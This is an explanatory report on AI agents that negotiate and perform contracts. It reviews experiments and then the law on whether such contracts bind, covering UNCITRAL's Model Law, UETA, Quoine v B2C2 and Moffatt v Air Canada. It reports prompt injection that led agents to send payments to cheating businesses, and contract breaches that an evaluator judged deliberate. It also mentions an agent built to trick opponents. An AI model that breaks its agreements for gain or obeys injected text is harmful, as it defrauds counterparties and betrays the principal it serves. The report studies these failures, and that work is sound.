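Manipulation can also harm the agent's own principal. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents, and had some businesses cheat by methods ranging from unsupported claims of awards and popularity to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injection. Agents also tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a business could win customers by answering quickly rather than by making a better offer. These models, too, date from 2025 or earlier.

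In a newer test, Liu and colleagues scripted a buyer that offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause to the written part of the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century or rent frozen for life. Sellers using GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently identified and rejected these clauses.

This result is mildly reassuring about 2026 models, but the test was small and the clauses were absurd. A real counterparty would more likely add a clause that looks normal, such as the automatic renewal in the hosting contract. Liu and colleagues didn't test prompt injection or an attacker who changes tactics after a refusal.

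A dishonest counterparty can also fail to pay or deliver and see how long the agent keeps performing its side of the deal. Sajja and colleagues paired their three models with programs that did this from the start. The models playing caterers started with $20 or $40. GPT-5.6 Sol never supplied a customer who hadn't paid, so it lost nothing. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.40 on average before it stopped supplying, and Claude Opus 5 lost $19.60.

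Opus 5 was also slow to react as a customer. It ended with about $16 less than a program that stopped paying as soon as the caterer missed a delivery. When the caterer broke the contract first, Opus 5 kept meeting its own obligations in 22% of the remaining weeks on average. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in less than 1% and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. These losses are errors of judgement, and a rule that suspends payments after a missed delivery would prevent most of them, though a firm would need to be sure that its contract allowed this.

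### Breaking agreements

Most bargaining experiments end when the parties agree. ContractSim continues through the eleven weeks of payments and deliveries that follow, so it can measure whether agents do what they agreed to do.

For this part, Sajja and colleagues used 180 contracts that the researchers had generated, so the agents weren't breaking promises they had negotiated themselves. Each model played the customer or the caterer against a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The agents couldn't communicate or renegotiate, and there was no court and no refund. Their instructions were to carry out the contract in the way that maximised their own gain.

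All three models often broke the contract when the other side had kept it:

| Model | Customer: games with an unprovoked breach | Customer: breaches judged deliberate | Caterer: games with an unprovoked breach | Caterer: breaches judged deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

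GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. It finished with an average of $366 in leftover money and food value, compared with $344 for a program that kept the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as caterer, stopped delivering once it worked out that the ingredients would cost more than the remaining payments.

The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. Sajja and colleagues varied the chance that a well-run caterer could fulfil the contract from 55% to 95%, and the breach rate stayed much the same. It also stayed high when they added clauses that excused some shortfalls, for example by letting the caterer make up a missed delivery later.

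Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged intent by reading the agents' reasoning and records and classifying each first breach. Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Opus 5.5 classified each case only once, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning. Still, the high figures for customers are plausible, because a customer who has the money has little excuse for not paying.

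Caterers had more ways to fail by accident than customers did. About two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran out of ingredients or cash, or took an action that didn't match its own plan. GPT-5.6 Sol misread the contract in 18% of its classified caterer breaches. Better planning or clearer terms would help prevent these failures, but wouldn't prevent customers from deliberately withholding payment.

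Some breaches are likely because AI agents agree to contracts that are hard to fulfil. In the negotiation stage of the study by Sajja and colleagues, only 77% of the contracts gave a competent caterer at least a 95% chance of fulfilling them. The agents added contingency clauses, which set out what happens if something goes wrong, only when the researchers suggested it, and these clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

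The deliberate breaches show that a firm can't assume its agent will treat a contract as binding just because the contract is in the prompt. But a firm can't use the breach rates to predict how often purchasing agents will cheat real suppliers, because the experiment made cheating easy. The last payment came after the last delivery, and a customer that withheld it faced no consequences, whereas a real customer might be sued or lose its supplier. The agents also weren't disobeying instructions, since they were told to maximise their gain and nobody told them to honour the contract.

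The scenario also affected the breach rate. Sajja and colleagues retold the same game as an AI hosting contract, with a start-up buying computing services and every sum multiplied by 1,000. Across both roles and all types of counterparty in a high-randomness condition, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach rose from 32% in the catering version to 57% in the hosting version. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's barely changed. In a hotel-cleaning version, with sums 100 times larger than in catering, the rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. The story and the stakes changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Either way, a firm that tests its agent on small orders may learn little about how the agent will handle a large hosting contract.

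### Instructions and enforcement

A short addition to the prompt prevented most of the breaches. Sajja and colleagues tried telling the agents to avoid unprovoked breaches and plan ahead, and also tried warning them that a breach might lose them future contracts with the same counterparty. These additions reduced the breach rates from between 16% and 90% to between 2.8% and 13.1%. They worked much better than the instruction to accept only worthwhile contracts, probably because an agent can easily pay a bill it had chosen not to pay, but can't follow an instruction that requires better judgement than it has.

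Keeping the contract cost the agents' principals money. With both additions, customers' results fell towards those of the program that always kept its word, so most of what they lost was money they had been withholding from the caterer. Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed above that level as a customer only because it kept breaching the contract.

Caterers did substantially worse than the program once they had these instructions. Withheld deliveries can't account for the whole difference, because the program wasn't withholding any. The models probably planned their purchases less efficiently, a mistake a more capable model might avoid.

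But the counterparty can't see the agent's prompt, and a firm that profits from breaches has little reason to add the instruction. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracting will need real institutional incentives. One option is software that carries out the promises automatically.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. Each scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Without a contract, the players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises.

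Wyse and colleagues tested six models, which broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, Llama Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, Qwen3-235B 39%, Llama Scout 53% and Qwen3-30B 94%. A promise counted as broken whether the player refused to pay or had run out of chips, so these figures don't separate bad faith from poor planning.

They then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game began:

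- A structured contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of chips when a payment falls due scores zero.
- A natural-language contract consists of the players' own conversation. Another AI model reads it before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A points contract has a player give some of its 20 points to the other when it reaches the goal. The game transfers them at the end.

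On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 79% of the time with a structured contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

Natural-language and structured contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. Players with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for players with structured contracts. They also cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under structured contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the natural-language contract made the models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed.

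On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the structured contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. On 39% of these boards, the points contract entitled only one of the players to receive any points from the other.

The study used no 2026 models, had each model play only against a copy of itself, and mostly ran one game per board for each kind of contract. ContractSim found frequent breaches in newer models but didn't test automatic enforcement, so the evidence that enforcement helps still comes from older models. Enforcement is also unusually easy in a board game, because the software tracks exactly who moved where and controls the players' chips.

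Some service-level terms come close to that. If the hosting company and the retailer agree on whose monitoring counts, software can measure an outage and deduct the $400 credit from the next invoice without asking either company's agent. Software can't do the same for a promise to respond helpfully to complaints. A contract that covers only outages also gives the retailer nothing if the servers stay up but run slowly. The retailer's agent would have to notice the gap and negotiate a new term, which the players in CT-Bench often failed to do once they had a contract.

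## Is a contract made by an AI system binding?

A firm whose AI agent has agreed to a bad contract will want to know whether it must honour the contract. In the hosting example, the retailer's program replied "Agreed" to an offer that nobody at either company had read. The retailer might argue that there is no contract because no human agreed to anything, or that there is a contract but the retailer is not a party to it because the software acted on its own.

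Whether a contract can exist without human review is a question of validity. Attribution, the legal step of treating a system's output as the act of a particular person, determines whose contract it is. In ordinary cases, US, English and German law and the UN's model law would all reject both of the retailer's arguments. The retailer has a better chance if its agent did something the retailer never set it up to do, and the law on such cases is much less settled.

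### Contracts that nobody has read

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislatures. Under Article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity or enforceability "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The rule applies whether a program deals with a person or with another program. It also protects single messages, such as an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. The law still covers a system that an employee watches over, because the definition requires only that the system be able to act without a person's review.

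The words "sole ground" leave every other objection open. A court can still refuse to enforce the hosting contract because a consumer-protection law forbids one of its terms, or because the two companies had agreed earlier that only a named employee could accept. Article 6 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on changing data, such as a market price.

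Some participants in the drafting doubted that such rules were necessary. One paragraph of Article 5 protects contracts that software performs, whether or not software formed them. UNCITRAL made that paragraph optional after some participants objected that it might imply these contracts would otherwise be invalid.

US state law had reached the same result 25 years earlier. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It applies where the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Under Section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. According to the official comment, people supply the necessary intention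 when they program and use the machine.

Under section 15, a message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form that the system can process, even if nobody knows it is there. The retailer therefore can't deny receiving the supplier's offer just because its staff didn't look at it.

But UETA doesn't supply missing terms. In one of the commissioners' examples, A emails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday and B emails back an acceptance. The emails count as writing, but the law on sales of goods makes the agreement unenforceable because neither email gives a quantity. A long chat between two language models could be unenforceable for a similar reason if a court couldn't tell what they had agreed to.

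The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to recognise a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but it explicitly requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person to be bound. E-SIGN contains no test for attribution, so courts must look to other law, usually state law.

### Whose contract it is

Article 7 of the Model Law begins with what the parties have agreed. A framework agreement, a contract made in advance to govern later automated deals, might provide that any order carrying the retailer's digital key counts as the retailer's. The rules of a trading platform can do the same for everyone who has accepted them. An agreed procedure can cover messages leading up to a contract as well as those that follow it.

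If there is no agreed procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL intends this to mean the person with the strongest link to the action, and its guide lists factors that may help a court to identify that person:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefited
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- what is customary in the trade or between the parties

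The user doesn't have to know about each step that the software takes.

This test is useful because many firms use AI agents that another company runs. UNCITRAL assumed in its earlier texts that a party to the contract, or someone acting for it, programmed or operated the system. The retailer's purchasing agent may run on a vendor's computers and use a third company's model. But the retailer set the budget, connected the agent to its supplier accounts and receives the hosting, so the agent's "Agreed" almost certainly counts as the retailer's. Any claim the retailer has against the vendor is separate.

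A user can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The unexpected outcome may still matter under other rules, such as those on mistake, but a court applies those rules only after deciding whose act it was. Attribution also doesn't establish liability. If the hosting company's system sends a notice ending the contract, Article 7 attributes the notice to the company, but other law determines whether the company was entitled to send it.

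Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew or intended, and these are awkward to apply when software negotiated for the party. UNCITRAL considered a rule requiring courts to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. It left the rule out, mainly because national requirements vary so much, so judges will have to decide what is relevant.

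Under Article 10, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. UNCITRAL intends this rule to cover breach of contract. For example, if the hosting company's software wrongly shuts down the retailer's servers, the company can't defend itself by blaming the software.

Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any manner. The official comment treats what a person's software does as the person's own act, and gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information. If the retailer claims that a hacker sent the "Agreed" message, the supplier might need evidence from a security procedure, such as an encryption key, to show that it came from the retailer's business.

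Negotiating in English is very different from placing an automatic stock order, and the commissioners anticipated that programs might become more capable. In their comment on the term "electronic agent", they assume that a program can act only within its preset programming. But they add that AI might one day allow programs to learn from experience and even write their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the term to recognise these new abilities.

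That comment makes it easy for a court to treat a language model as an electronic agent and apply Section 14, but it helps less with attribution. The commissioners reasoned that the user of a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own, and they didn't explain whether a program that acts autonomously would still be a tool in this sense. The Act's introduction suggests that the user would be bound anyway, since it describes machines' actions as binding whoever uses them, with or without human review.

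### Who has adopted the Model Law

There is no clear evidence that any state has enacted the Model Law. The 1 September 2026 edition of UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for the Model Law, so it does not show whether any state has enacted it.

In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. Under its new section 14B, a contract made by an "automated message system" isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed the system's individual actions or the resulting contract. This resembles Article 5 of the Model Law, but the term and most of the wording come from an older UN treaty, the Electronic Communications Convention of 2005. The amendment adds no rule on attribution and nothing like Article 10, so it doesn't enact the Model Law as a whole. It takes effect only on a date fixed by proclamation.

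Another new section helps decide when a message is an offer. If a company publishes a proposal to the world at large, for example on a website that takes orders, it is only inviting offers unless it clearly shows that it intends to be bound. Under this rule, an AI agent that posts a general price list would not usually commit its principal. The section doesn't cover a proposal addressed to one customer, like the one in the hosting example.

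Other countries may follow. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth adopted a template statute in September 2025 to help its members bring in UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. Canada, though, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's electronic-commerce model laws since the first, from 1996. Options under consideration in the European Union range from writing the Model Law into legislation to publishing model contract terms, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Model terms would bind only the companies that chose to use them.

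The case for a common rule is strongest in cross-border trade. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that countries' differing rules on whether an AI's declarations are valid hinder the use of AI in international supply chains. But the Model Law would remove only some of those differences, because it leaves the rules on mistake, consumer protection and most other contract law to each country.

### England and Germany

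English law does not rely on a special statute, because courts have long accepted that a business can contract through a machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic car park made an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the motorist accepted by using it. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the High Court accepted that insurers could conclude contracts through an automated system without anyone intervening at the time.

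English courts also judge agreement objectively, by what a party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe. A retailer that connects a purchasing agent to a supplier therefore can't easily avoid a contract by arguing that none of its staff had thought about it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021) that existing law could handle contracts performed by computer code without new legislation. It mainly considered code that follows fixed rules, so its conclusion offers less support for applying existing law to language models.

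German contract law is based on the declaration of intent, a statement by which a person means to bring about a legal result. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice held that this declaration comes from the person who uses a computer system, not from the system itself. In that case, a customer booked two airline seats online and typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's system confirmed the booking anyway.

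The court asked how a human recipient could reasonably have understood the messages, not how the software was likely to process them. The booking page had warned that names couldn't be changed later, so the airline hadn't agreed to carry a passenger to be named afterwards, and there was no contract for the second seat. If courts apply the same approach to two AI agents, the hosting contract would mean what a reasonable person at either company would understand from the messages, even if both programs had processed them differently.

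### Why the contract binds the user

Legal scholars disagree about why a firm should answer for what its AI agent says. The simplest theory treats the system as a tool, like a telephone or a vending machine. It underlies UETA and the Model Law, and it gives suppliers certainty because they don't have to investigate what the retailer's software was told to do. The main objection is that an AI system, unlike a telephone, generates its own messages. If an employee types "find us good hosting" and the software negotiates twenty clauses, it is hard to argue that the employee intended each of them.

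Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), would instead apply agency law by analogy. The firm would answer for deals within its system's actual or apparent authority, as it does for an employee's. This distinguishes cases that the tool theory tends to treat alike. If the supplier knew that the retailer had forbidden automatic renewal, the system had neither kind of authority to accept it, so the retailer would not be bound. Under the tool theory, the acceptance would still be the retailer's act, and the retailer would need another rule, such as mistake, to get out of it.

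The analogy between software and a human agent has gaps besides software's inability to consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the counterparty, while software has no money to pay with. Supporters of the analogy can answer that courts could borrow the rules on authority without borrowing the rest. They can point to ancient Rome, where slaves could make contracts that bound their masters although the law didn't treat slaves as legal persons. But the counterparty would still have nobody to sue when the software had no authority at all, unless the law made the user responsible anyway.

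In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz considers firms that give a program only a vague goal and can't predict or explain how it will act. She doubts that using such a program shows an intention to accept the resulting terms. She proposes treating the program as a "constructive agent", so that the law attributes its acts to the firm. A critic could reply that firms already sign standard terms they haven't read and give employees equally vague instructions. In both cases, the firm has chosen to accept a range of possible results, although the range is harder to foresee when a language model is negotiating.

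In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems don't have intentions as people do, the law should apply objective standards of behaviour to them and to the people and companies that use them. Most of their discussion concerns other areas of law, such as harm caused by AI, but the approach fits contract law easily because courts already judge agreement mainly by what the parties say and do. An objective standard works well for deciding what "Agreed" meant, but it doesn't by itself show that it was the retailer who agreed, rather than the software vendor or a hacker.

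A more radical proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, so that it could be a party to the contract or a true legal agent. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. By 2020, Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner has suggested giving software only enough legal capacity to represent its user.

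Giving the program full legal personality wouldn't help the hosting company much. A contract with a program is worth little unless the program has money or insurance, and a retailer could use the program to shield its own assets from claims. The law could require the program to hold capital, but a retailer that wants a separate entity with its own capital can already set up a subsidiary. UNCITRAL instead treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

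### When an agent breaks a private limit

The theories mostly agree when a purchasing agent does what its user wanted, but they differ in their reasoning when it breaks a private limit, as the retailer's agent did by accepting automatic renewal. Under the Model Law's test, the renewal is still the retailer's act, because the retailer was using the agent to buy hosting. Under agency law, applied by analogy, the agent lacked actual authority, so the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority.

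The supplier could point to the retailer's own conduct, such as giving the agent an account in the retailer's name and paying for earlier orders. It could add that renewal clauses are common in hosting contracts. Because the supplier never saw the instruction against renewal, the retailer is likely to lose on this theory too.

The result changes if the supplier could see the limit. If the retailer's purchasing terms had stated that only a named manager could agree to renewals, a supplier that had received those terms could hardly claim to believe that the agent could agree to one. A supplier should also be wary of an unusual deal. If an agent that normally spends $4,000 a month on hosting agrees to a ten-year lease of a data centre, a reasonable supplier would check with a person before relying on the agreement.

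Apparent authority is harder to apply when the supplier also uses an AI agent, because nobody at the supplier formed a belief about the particular deal. A court might look at what the supplier's staff believed when they allowed their system to trade with the retailer's, or ask what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from the same facts. The tool theory avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A supplier would therefore be better off arguing first that the message was the retailer's act, with apparent authority as a fallback.

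Attribution also has limits. Suppose the retailer's customer-service chatbot contacts the supplier and orders servers. Under Article 7, the supplier would have to show that the retailer was using the chatbot "for that purpose". The retailer deployed the chatbot and would receive the servers, but it never set the chatbot up to buy anything, so a court could decide either way. The supplier's case on apparent authority would be weak unless the retailer had done something to suggest that the chatbot was authorized to buy.

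A principal can also make an unauthorised deal binding by its later conduct. Under US agency law, it ratifies the deal if it knows the important facts and behaves as though it accepts the deal. If the retailer discovers the renewal clause and carries on under the renewed contract, it may lose the argument that its agent had no authority to agree. It would be safer to object in writing as soon as the first invoice arrives.

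### What tribunals have decided about chatbots

The best-known case about an AI system's promise, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), didn't decide whether the system had made a contract. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website before booking his flights. It told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after his ticket was issued. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow refunds for completed travel, and the airline refused to pay.

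British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave him false information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, for a total of about C$812 with interest and fees.

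The legal basis matters because misrepresentation and contract require different proof. A customer who sues for breach of contract has to show that the company made a promise and broke it, but not that it was careless. Moffatt's claim was for misrepresentation, so he had to prove carelessness and reliance, and his damages compensated him for a loss. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had changed the terms of his ticket. The decision broadly supports attributing a chatbot's statements to the company, since the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

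Moffatt v. Air Canada is a modest precedent, though. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT launched, so it was probably much simpler than current systems.

In a more recent case, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result, according to Chinese media reports from January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and had promised to pay the user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot, and the court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't make a declaration of intent, and that this promise wasn't the company's declaration either. The company hadn't used the chatbot to make promises of that kind, and the user had no reasonable basis for relying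 on one.

The two decisions can be reconciled because the chatbots served different purposes. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its services, and customers could be expected to ask about refunds. The Chinese company provided a general-purpose chatbot, and few people would expect one to offer compensation on the company's behalf. A hosting company that installs a chatbot to quote prices would be much closer to Air Canada's position, and a customer who accepted a quote would have a stronger contract claim than Moffatt did.

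Neither case involved two AI agents negotiating with each other, and there seems to be no well-known judgment from 2025 or 2026 that did. The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades between automated programs, which mainly concerned the law of mistake. In 2019 the trial judge compared the programs to a kitchen blender, which does what its user set it to do. But he stressed that these programs were deterministic, and he left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own.

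## When can a party get out of a deal its AI system should not have made?

A firm whose AI agent has made a binding but bad contract will look first to the law of mistake, which in limited cases releases people from contracts they never meant to make. A buyer who overpays because she misjudged the market is still bound by the contract. She can usually escape only if she was wrong about something fundamental, such as the price in the contract, and the seller knew or should have known of the mistake.

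That test depends on what people knew when they made the contract, but when two unsupervised programs make one, nobody knows about it until later. The leading case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

### The midnight trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped placing offers.

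Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. On 19 April, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether and might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program based its prices on other people's orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, but B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for times when there were too few orders.

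The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible.

Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website saying that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The statement would have settled the matter, but the court held that it wasn't part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given users enough notice. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid for mistake.

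### What the programmer knew

Singapore law gives a party two ways out of a contract when only that party was mistaken. At common law, the contract is void, meaning it never existed, if the mistake was about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. Equity, a more flexible body of rules that courts use alongside the common law, can apply if the other party should have known of the mistake but didn't, and also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party has it set aside.

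Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. Four of the five refused, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs without knowing whether a contract would result or on what terms, and hadn't bargained for a chance to review it. The majority looked instead at the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether Boonen wrote the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

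The majority held that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one. This answered critics of the trial judgment, who had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority also took into account what the programmer learns after writing the program, up to the moment of contract, so that a firm can't discover a fault in the market and let its program go on exploiting it.

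Boonen passed the test because he had added the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he hadn't thought there was a real possibility of anyone accepting it. The trial judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority gave the email little weight because the contracts already existed.

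The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about the circumstances of the contract, not about one of its terms. Both programs had worked as their designers intended, and the price was the one they produced. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down. This part of the ruling could matter a great deal to users of AI agents, because wrongly assuming that an agent will work properly seems like the same kind of mistake.

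### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, agreed that Quoine could not rely on the common law but would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the programs had done. He thought the answer was plain because B2C2 itself had recognised a breakdown as soon as it looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and traders hadn't submitted to them unconditionally.

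He didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He was more concerned about outsiders. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and a buyer who paid a fair price in good faith deserves protection. This was partly why he preferred equity, which allows a court to refuse to set a contract aside when doing so would hurt such a buyer. Nobody in the case had argued that these resales should prevent relief.

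The majority considered the hypothetical observer in his test artificial, but it is also artificial to judge a trade made in April 2017 by what one man was thinking when he wrote a line of code the year before.

### When nobody wrote the pricing rule

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs such as B2C2's. The judges could ask why the price was 10 bitcoin because Boonen had chosen that number, but often nobody chooses the number that a language model offers or accepts.

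Suppose the hosting company's system offers a year of servers at $40 a month instead of $4,000, and the retailer's agent accepts within a second. The engineers who trained the retailer's model knew nothing about this supplier, and the vendor that built the agent may never have heard of either company. The retailer's employee told the agent to find cheap hosting but had no price in mind.

The Singapore Court of Appeal referred to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", which points to the employee. The test would work well if she had told the agent to look for pricing errors and accept them before anyone noticed. It would also catch someone like the person who wrote Inject+Voss, an agent in the MIT-led competition, because that person planned how it would trick its opponents into revealing their limits.

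If she had only asked for a low price, she would probably have no guilty knowledge under the test, even if the agent had concluded in its recorded reasoning that $40 was surely an error. The law doesn't treat software as having a mind, so it is doubtful that the agent's reasoning could count as the retailer's knowledge. It could still be evidence that the error was obvious. An obvious error would be enough under Lord Mance's test, which doesn't depend on who, if anyone, set the price.

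The programmer test also gives firms a reason not to read their agents' logs. A retailer's staff might learn something from the logs that lets the other party undo a profitable contract. The court said that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge, but a firm that runs thousands of negotiations and reads few of them could plausibly say that it skipped the rest only to save money.

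### Article 8 of the Model Law

UNCITRAL offers a rule written for such cases. Article 8 of its Model Law begins from the principle that a firm bears the risk of what its system does. It then makes an exception with two conditions, and both must hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

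If both conditions hold, the other party can't rely on the system's action. Depending on what the system did, the user could then deny that there is a contract, deny that the contract includes a particular clause, or defeat a claim for breach. The two parties can agree on a different rule.

The first condition is objective, so a dealer's sincere surprise is not enough. A court would consider the type of deal, the customs of the trade and what the user had been told about the system. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the user, knowing of it from the start, would have refused the contract or accepted only fundamentally different terms.

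Article 8 covers systems that malfunction, systems that outsiders interfere with, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It therefore suits language models better than the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, which treated the fact that both programs had worked as intended as a reason against relief. Article 8 doesn't cover a person's typing error.

In the $40 hosting case, the supplier would probably succeed. It could hardly have expected a price 99% too low, and a reasonable buyer would have noticed it. The second condition might be harder to meet because nobody at the retailer saw the offer. UNCITRAL's guide says this condition is met if a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, but it doesn't say whether to imagine that person reading a message that only software read. If so, Article 8 comes close to Lord Mance's view; otherwise it has the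 same gap as the programmer test.

The first condition may also become harder to meet as AI failures become better known. A firm that has read about chatbots inventing discounts will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have expected its own system to do the same. A sensible court would ask whether the firm could have expected the particular deal, because otherwise Article 8 would protect only those who didn't know that AI systems make such mistakes.

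The rule is mostly a proposal for now. Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the Model Law. Some participants in the drafting thought a special rule was unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law, so the article leaves existing rules on mistake in place.

### Errors by people who deal with machines

US state law offers a more specific way out, but it mainly protects individuals dealing with another party's automated system. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, they can undo the effect of their own error if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The standard example is a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. She must report the error promptly once she learns of it, return or destroy what she received as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from it. The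 seller can't remove this protection through its terms.

A company can't use this rule when its own chatbot makes the error, because "individual" means a human being. Under another rule in Section 10, if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors in transmission and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws left the matter to the existing law of mistake.

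The outcome is less clear when a shopper's own AI assistant orders 100 items. She could argue that the assistant is only her tool, so its error counts as hers. The shop could reply that section 10 covers errors made by the individual, and she made none.

The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European law, addressed consumers' use of such software in its 2025 model rules on digital assistants. These rules are broader than UNCITRAL's, covering both the contract to supply the assistant and the effects of using it to make other contracts. Like the Model Law, they are a template for legislation, so consumers can't rely on them until a legislature enacts them.

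### Terms that companies can agree on in advance

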